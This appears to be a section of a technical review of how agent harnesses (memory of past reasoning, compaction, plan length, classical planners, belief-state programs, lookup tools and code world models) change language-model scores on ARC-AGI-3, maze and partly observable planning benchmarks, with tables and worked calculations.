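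Forgetting of this kind can easily be mistaken for brittleness. A more complicated level takes more moves and involves more facts, so a harness that drops old messages hurts performance more there, even if the model reasons equally well on every level. The published averages don't show whether the gap between harnesses widens as the games progress, but scores broken down by level would.

OpenAI changed both settings in its own harness. It returned the model's private reasoning to it at the next step, and when a conversation became too long, it summarised the conversation instead of cutting off the beginning, which OpenAI calls compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also wrote only about a sixth as much text, because it still had its earlier conclusions in the prompt and needed less reasoning for each move. It finished all six levels of one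 game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

The model and the games were the same in both conditions, so the improvement is good evidence that the official harness lowered the model's score, even though OpenAI had an interest in a higher one. It is less clear which setting helped more, because OpenAI describes a benefit from each but gives numbers only for the two together.

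### More memory or more reasoning

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a similar comparison for OpenAI's next model. The comparison used the semi-private set, 55 games that the foundation keeps off the internet. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction to shorten long conversations. The foundation ran both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before replying. The table gives the scores in percent.

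| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The two figures people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from rows with different levels of reasoning effort. At equal effort, the adapter's better memory added between 36 and 80 points. Going from no reasoning to the maximum added 27 points with the Standard harness and only 2 with the adapter. GPT-6 Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. Scores with the adapter are so close to 100% that they leave little room for improvement, so effort might still make a difference with it on harder games.

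In the bottom row, where reasoning is off, the adapter still raised the score by about 61 points. There should be little or no private reasoning to preserve in that setting, so most of the gain probably came from how the adapter handled old turns. This casts doubt on the simplest explanation, that the adapter helps because it preserves reasoning.

Under the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra also scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. Perhaps a model without private reasoning reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model on the low setting reasons privately and loses the result. Comparing the replies at the two settings could test this guess.

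Better memory also saved time and money. The adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast overall, and they used 49% fewer tokens on the combinations of game and effort that both harnesses solved. With the Standard harness, switching reasoning off nearly doubled the run's cost, from $26,098 at maximum effort to $49,791. A likely reason is that a model that doesn't understand a game keeps trying actions until it reaches the limit.

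With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The model had good memory in this setup, but it had to discover the rules of the games as it went. The result is important evidence against the claim by Sandfuchs and colleagues that the best reasoning models still take inefficient routes. However, it doesn't transfer directly to partly hidden mazes, and the foundation itself points out that the games are deterministic and have a narrow, closed format.

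### Which score describes the model

OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. Many reports compared this with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the semi-private games. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW objected that the older model had played with the Standard harness, and admitted having made the same comparison. Under the same conditions, the new model scored 62.7%.

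TNW is right about that comparison, but its headline goes further and credits the harness with the 99.9%. That is less convincing because the 62.7% also depends on a harness. Any model needs a program to assemble its input before it can play these games. The adapter also uses documented features available to any developer, as TNW acknowledges.

The foundation originally wanted no special harnesses on its official leaderboard because it feared that people would build their own knowledge of the games into the software. It cited a harness from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. This suggests that a harness can contain a strategy that works for one game but doesn't help with others.

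Keeping a model's own reasoning is different, because it adds no human knowledge of the puzzle. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, accepted this distinction after OpenAI's July experiment. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to all of a company's customers. Since September the foundation has published both scores. It still argues that the Standard harness is the best way to compare companies, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed with it. OpenAI argues that its models learn to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and that its products run them that way.

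The adapter score is a better guide than the Standard score to whether prompted control breaks down. The people who set the human baseline could remember their thoughts between moves, so a harness that erases the model's thoughts gives it a handicap they didn't have. The Standard score measures only how well a model can pick up a task from its own notes.

In the older maze experiments, Sandfuchs and colleagues gave the models neither notes nor their own earlier reasoning, so the weaker reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, might also have done better with more memory.

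The choice of harness also affects which company appears to lead. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports both scores for two newer models from the foundation's December 4 results, and the Standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's *Results* gives one score per model without naming the harness. Its score for Gemini 4 Argon matches the adapter score in Faisal's article, so its score for Claude probably comes from an adapter too.

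| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 (probably) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The four models score within 3 points of one another with the adapter but are more than 30 points apart with the Standard harness, where Claude moves from third place to first. Models that are almost equally good at the games can evidently differ widely in how well they manage with notes alone.

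### Why sending everything doesn't solve the problem

In long games, the whole history would not fit in the model's input, so the harm from forgetting cannot be avoided by keeping everything. By frame 708 of one game, the complete frames would contain about 2.9 million cells. OpenAI's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, uses roughly one token per character of these grids, so the history would be more than 16 times as long as the 175,000 tokens that OpenAI allowed in its harness.

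At that frame, GPT-6 Astra wrote the note "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. The note is 37 characters long, less than a hundredth of the length of a frame. The foundation found that the model's notes tracked objects, rules and unfinished plans in a similar shorthand, and were more precise than those of other models. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls this impressive but says that nobody knows how robust the ability is. The difference between the two harnesses supports his caution, since even these notes left out much of what the model needed.

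A long input can reduce performance even when it fits in the context window. OpenAI says a fuller input can slightly impair its models, which is one reason it prefers summaries to keeping the window almost full. TNW cites tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in which GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessor at reasoning over long inputs, though it did better at long work tasks.

The harm can be severe in small models, as Yang and colleagues found with Llama 3.1 8B. In MultiNet v2.0-Gridworld, keeping the previous turns as a chat worked barely better than keeping no history.

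Extra history can harm performance. The model has to find the few facts that matter among many that don't. Past mistakes in the input can make new ones more likely, as Sinha and colleagues found with running totals. A wrong theory about the rules may also stay in the notes long after the model should have dropped it. Giving the model its earlier reasoning carries the same risk, but in ARC-AGI-3 the benefit was clearly larger.

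Deciding what to keep is easier when the rules are known, as in the household tasks of Chittepu and colleagues. A player who doesn't know the rules can't safely choose what to keep, because an object that does nothing on the first level may matter on the fourth. A summary may leave that object out, while a full log may bury it among hundreds of nearly identical frames.

Another solution is to store the complete history outside the model's input and let the model search it with code. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place for this idea in the 2026 ARC Prize paper competition. The model can look up an old detail when it becomes relevant, without having to predict that it would matter. But searching the history requires a tool, so the system no longer relies on the prompt alone.

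### Is this still prompt-only control?

Keeping a model's reasoning between actions does not by itself change the kind of control. The weights stay fixed during play, and the harness supplies the reasoning as part of the history $h_t$, along with earlier observations and actions. Compaction is a more borderline case because the model sees a summary instead of the original record. But many harnesses already select what the model sees, and the map in Sandfuchs and colleagues' mazes arguably helps the model more than a summary does.

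The foundation gives the models no tools, but it concedes that a company could use some behind its interface, where outsiders can't see them. It is also unclear how much the models have trained on similar games. The foundation believes that models were trained on tasks like those in its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not the companies intended it. In one test, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's code for turning numbers into colours, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different from the public ones, so a model is unlikely to succeed by memorising the public games, but training on many similar games could still help.

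As far as outsiders can tell, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% using prompt-only control with good memory. Other systems go beyond prompt-only control by having the model write and run a program of the game. One such system scored about 99% on the public games in Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*.

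## Does planning further ahead, or handing work to a planner, help?

Even with good memory, a model under next-action control chooses only one move before it sees the result. This could be a weakness, since a model that never has to produce a whole route may never plan one. The model could instead commit to several moves at a time, or leave part of the work to a program.

Planning further ahead or handing work to a planner may help because it gives the model information that the harness had left out or discarded. In that case, the harness was limiting performance. But if the prompt already contained everything the model needed and the model used it badly, the gain points to a limit of the model.

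### Longer and shorter plans

Huang and colleagues compared short and long plans in two text environments. One is the coin game from earlier, with all the connections between rooms hidden. The other is a set of 100 household problems, modelled on ALFWorld, in which the model must move an object to another room of a five-room home without knowing where anything is. The conservative agents make short plans, which come close to next-action control but may include several moves at a time. The aggressive agents make long plans by guessing the missing facts.

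The table gives averages over DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B for the coin game, and over DeepSeek and Qwen for the household problems. A plan counts as rejected when the environment does not allow one of its actions.

| Task and type of plan | Solved (%) | Rejected plans per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game, short plans | 100 | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Coin game, long plans | 99 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
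| Coin game, long plans with hints | 100 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Household, short plans | 100 | 0.7 | 5.8 |
| Household, long plans | 99 | 2.8 | 3.7 |

The hints are statistics about the floor plans, for example that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of cases. Only the long planners received them, so the third row reflects both longer plans and extra information.

Both strategies solved nearly everything, and the choice between them depends on what a mistake costs. Let $c$ be the cost of calling the model and $f$ the cost of a rejected plan. Without hints, long plans are cheaper in the coin game if

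$$3.8c + 2.8f < 4.4c + 0.04f$$

which means that a rejected plan must cost less than about a fifth of a call. With hints, it may cost up to about 1.2 calls. In a maze, bumping into a wall costs one step, so guessing is often reasonable. Huang and colleagues recommend short plans where errors are expensive or permanent, as in a laboratory procedure.

Both strategies took more work when the coin was farther away. The long planners without hints had an average of 1.9 plans rejected when the coin was two moves away and 4.2 when it was five or six moves away. Over the same distances, the short planners, which planned only as far as the known rooms, went from 3.1 calls to 6.6, but they still solved every problem in these small buildings.

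The comparison leaves some doubt. Success rates this close to 100% are too high to show a difference in ability, and a model had at least nine attempts at each coin problem. Huang and colleagues also don't report how many moves the language models made, so long plans might have produced shorter or longer routes. But the result agrees with the trials by Guruprasad and colleagues, where models did best with one action per turn.

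Next-action control limits how much a model does between observations, but not how far ahead it can think. A reasoning model may consider twenty moves before it replies with one.

Hybrid planners, which start with long plans and switch to short ones after some failures, did fairly well. With hints, they had about 1.1 plans rejected and needed 2.9 calls per coin problem. They may be safer when the hints are unreliable, but Huang and colleagues tested only exactly correct hints, taken from the same floor plans as the problems. The models that wrote formal descriptions relied heavily on the hints, and Gemini sometimes reasserted a likely connection after observations had shown that it did not exist.

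### Handing the route to a classical planner

A classical planner reliably keeps track of its position on a long route, but it needs a correct description of the problem. When Huang and colleagues had language models write that description in a formal language for the household problems, DeepSeek's success rate fell from 98–100% to 63–75%, and Qwen's fell from 100% to 26–30%. Gemini, which was tested on only ten problems per method, solved nine or ten of them with the planner.

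The errors in the coin game help explain this. Even with every connection listed, DeepSeek solved only 69% of the problems when it wrote the description under the rules for short plans. In nearly all of its failures, it copied the agent's starting room into the description instead of the current one, so the planner found a good route from the wrong place. Most of Qwen's failures with the full map were errors in its use of the formal language.

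Using the planner thus relieved these models of choosing rooms, which they did well, and gave them a job they did badly. In mazes like those of Sandfuchs and colleagues, the harness already holds an exact map, so a search program could solve the maze without any translation by a language model, but the model would then have nothing to decide.

### A program that keeps the belief state

Weighing uncertain evidence can also be done outside the model. Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine, for example, calculates the belief state for the model.

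They tested it on the Tiger problem, a standard exercise in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. Listening costs 1 point and gives the right side 85% of the time. A player who opens a door after a single reading can expect

$$0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$$

points. Two readings that agree raise the probability to about 0.97 and the expected result to +6.7, so it pays to listen again.

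GPT-4o did not do this on its own. When it saw only the latest observation, it opened a door immediately in all 40 games and chose the safe one in 32. It did exactly as well when it kept a written description of its beliefs. When it received the calculated probabilities, it listened 1.45 times on average and chose the safe door in 38 games.

The change in behaviour is clear, but the size of the gain is uncertain. In a separate run of 25 games with the same prompt and settings, GPT-4o with the engine chose correctly in only 21, or 84%. The evidence is weaker still from a larger task, in which the model had to scan and attack six computers. Each computer might be vulnerable, so there were 64 possible states. The average scores were 7.9 with beliefs in words, −2.8 with the engine and −5.4 with only the latest observation, and the margins of error overlap heavily. These results don't support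 the abstract's claim of better returns in both tasks.

The model acted too soon in the Tiger problem even though it could have combined the readings itself, so this failure is a limit of the model. It may be specific to older models, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the test included no reasoning model. The engine also needs the true probabilities of every observation and every change of state, which an explorer in an unfamiliar maze does not have.

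### Learning the rules from a few recorded runs

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement with a system called Pinductor. A language model reads ten recorded runs and writes a program that describes how the environment starts, how actions change it, what the player sees and what earns a reward. The recordings contain actions, observations and rewards, but never the hidden state.

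To test a program, Pinductor draws many guesses about the hidden state and uses the program to move each one forward through the recorded actions. At every step it compares the observation that a guess predicts with the recorded one. If $d$ is the distance between the two, the guess receives a weight proportional to

$$e^{-d/\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ sets how strictly it punishes a mismatch. A program whose guesses keep predicting the recorded observations gets a high score. The language model then sees the worst mismatches and revises the code. During play, the same weighted guesses serve as the belief state, and a search algorithm chooses the actions.

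Pinductor was tested on two partly hidden grid tasks. It won 83% of its episodes when crossing a room with lava and 80% when finding a goal among four rooms. When it used a program from a single model call, without revision, it won 8% and 5%. A language model that chose actions directly from the history scored close to zero on both tasks. The gain therefore came from testing and revising the program, not just from the model's general knowledge of such worlds.

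Repeated testing helps because the model's first draft varies so much. When Six and colleagues sent an identical request 50 times in a block-stacking task, 36% of the replies contained an exactly correct program. If the replies are independent, the chance that at least one of five is correct is

$$1 - 0.64^5 \approx 0.89$$

The system still has to identify the correct rules, and the recordings don't always contain enough information to do so. In the block task, Pinductor won 60% of episodes, while the same search algorithm won 97% when given the true rules. Six and colleagues attribute the gap to the rule for what the gripper does at the end of the row, which the recordings didn't determine.

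The system failed the medium and hard versions of Minesweeper even with the true rules, because it needed 30 or 54 safe clicks in a row. A player whose clicks are each 95% safe would survive 30 of them only about 21% of the time. This weakness is in the program that tracks beliefs and searches, so a better language model would not help.

Pinductor's designers chose recordings that cover the informative parts of each task, listed what a state contains (such as the grid, the player's position and any carried object), and wrote the distance measure by hand. A model that is simply prompted for each move in a maze usually gets less preparation.

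### Looking up one cell at a time

The tools in *GraphWalk* are much simpler. The maze is stored in a database, and one tool lists the open cells next to any cell the model names. A second tool checks whether the visited cells form a connected path. Neither tool searches for a route. *GraphWalk* compares this setup with one-shot planning from the complete map, using ten 10×10 mazes in which half the cells are walls.

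| Model | Solved from the full map | Solved with the tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 10 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 10 | not tested |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 10 | not tested |

Most of the instruction-tuned models did much better with the tools, although the tools gave them less information about the walls than the full map did. Without tools, these models failed even with the map in the prompt, so the failure was a limit of the models. The two reasoning models did not have this limit at this size.

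Besides revealing neighbours, the tools gave feedback after each query, marked the cells the model had visited, and stated each cell's straight-line distance to the goal. The model could also ask about a distant cell without walking there, so leaving a dead end took no extra moves. Any of these features could explain much of the gain. Testing the tools without the marks and distances would show how much the lookups themselves contribute. The same doubt applies to Jiang and colleagues' junction program.

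A second experiment suggests that such tools matter more as the environment grows. The models answered questions about networks with meaningless names, such as which nodes lie within a few links of a given one. As the networks grew from 100 to 500 nodes, o4-mini dropped from 49% correct to 4%. Its prompt contained the whole network in both cases, so it failed to use information it had. GPT-4.1 dropped from 29% to 27% with lookup tools, and from 18% to 11% without them. However, the larger networks also had more kinds of nodes and links, so size isn't the only difference between them, and the experiment didn't test o4-mini with the tools.

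### Writing the rules of a game as a program

In ARC-AGI-3, where nobody explains the rules, several systems have the model write them down as code. The program takes a state and an action and predicts the next screen. Before planning with it, a system can rerun the program on every recorded move and accept it only if

$$f(s_t, a_t) = o_{t+1} \quad \text{for every recorded step } t$$

where $f$ is the program's prediction and $o_{t+1}$ the screen that actually followed. If one screen differs, the model has to correct a rule or change what it treats as part of the state. Once the program passes, the model can try out hundreds of moves in it without spending a single action in the game.

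Passing the test shows only that the program fits what has happened so far. In the 6×6 maze, a program that treats every unseen cell as open would reproduce the first observation and still send the robot into the dead end. The player still has to explore by choosing actions that could prove the program wrong.

Schema, a system by Zeng and colleagues, belongs to this family. It scored 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its announcement as quoted by westurner on Hacker News. In OpenAI's test, better memory alone brought GPT-5.6 Sol to only 38.3%, so code probably adds something beyond memory, at least for that model. But the harnesses differ in too many ways to attribute the whole difference to code.

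NVIDIA's AVO system scored 100% on the 25 public games without being built around an explicit program of each game's rules. NVIDIA chose this design deliberately, although AVO can write and run code. The system keeps earlier results and conclusions in a persistent memory, and a supervisor checks for stagnation or repeated cycles and can redirect the main agent. AVO was first used to speed up code for graphics processors, and NVIDIA connected it to the games in August 2026. With Claude Opus 5, it completed all 183 levels in 6,624 actions.

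NVIDIA contrasts this with a score of about 30% for the model alone. The figure comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which lists 30.16% at the "High" reasoning setting, the only one tested on these games. NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to AVO, because the reasoning setting and the evaluation also changed. It gives a closer comparison with VISTA, another system that used Claude Opus 5, which completed the same 183 levels in 7,542 actions. AVO needed about 12% fewer actions, but these two systems also differ in several ways.

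Other systems have reached similar scores. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes an agent that repeatedly plans, carries out the plan and records the results. It keeps its history in a log outside the prompt and looks up only the relevant parts, and it wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. Since such different designs all come close to 100%, the choice of planner probably matters less than letting the model keep and use what it has learned. The low scores in the official harness were therefore largely due to the harness itself.

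The best support for this reading is GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on non-public games, which it reached without tools from the harness. According to ARC Prize, the model's shorthand notes expressed the games' mechanics as logical rules, so it apparently did in text what the other systems ask a model to do in code. Schema, AVO and Strands Agents were all scored on public games, which developers could study while building the systems, so their scores are weaker evidence of how they would do on new games.

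### Tools that do not help

Access to tools does not guarantee a high score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a version of the OpenClaw harness with memory and code execution that scored 5.2% on the public games in May 2026. Another system, which creates memory, skills and helper agents from its own record of play, scored 20.5% in June. These scores may reflect weaker models as much as weaker harnesses.

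The first milestone prize for the games had similar results. ARC Prize reports that two of the three winning systems simply had the model pick one action at a time. The third, by Tufa Labs, had a small Qwen model write code, but the team found that hand-crafted tools hurt its results and credited its progress to image input and better base models. A tool built on its designer's assumptions about a game can mislead the model when the game works differently.

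Some models seem to benefit more than others from being given the rules. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) had GPT-5.6 write manuals for the games and gave them to the cheaper Gemini 3.7 Flash, which then scored 96.42. Gemini could evidently act on rules that another model had worked out, but only a run without the manuals would show how much they helped. By contrast, the small model Qwen3.8-27B gained almost nothing when Ning and colleagues told it the rules of their *Witness* puzzles.

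### Training the model to act

Developers can also train the model itself, though how much this helps depends on what the training teaches. On Kim and colleagues' grids, Llama-3-8B did far better after learning to write out a search than after learning only to give moves. Both versions acted one step at a time, so the weaker one did worse because it lacked a search procedure, which no change to the harness's memory would have provided.

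Learning by trial and error alone needs far more experience. Six and colleagues compared Pinductor, which played three episodes in each environment, with agents that had no language model and trained for a thousand. DreamerV3, which learns to predict its environment and also received the ten recorded runs, performed about as well as Pinductor, doing better at unlocking a door and worse at crossing the lava. Pinductor used about 330 times less interaction because its language model had already learned roughly how doors, keys and walls behave.

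Training and a good harness can also work together. An image-based agent on the community leaderboard scored 63.1%, but it carries learned weights from one game and level to the next, so it is no longer controlled by a prompt alone. Measuring how much the training contributed would require running the same agent with its weights frozen from the start.
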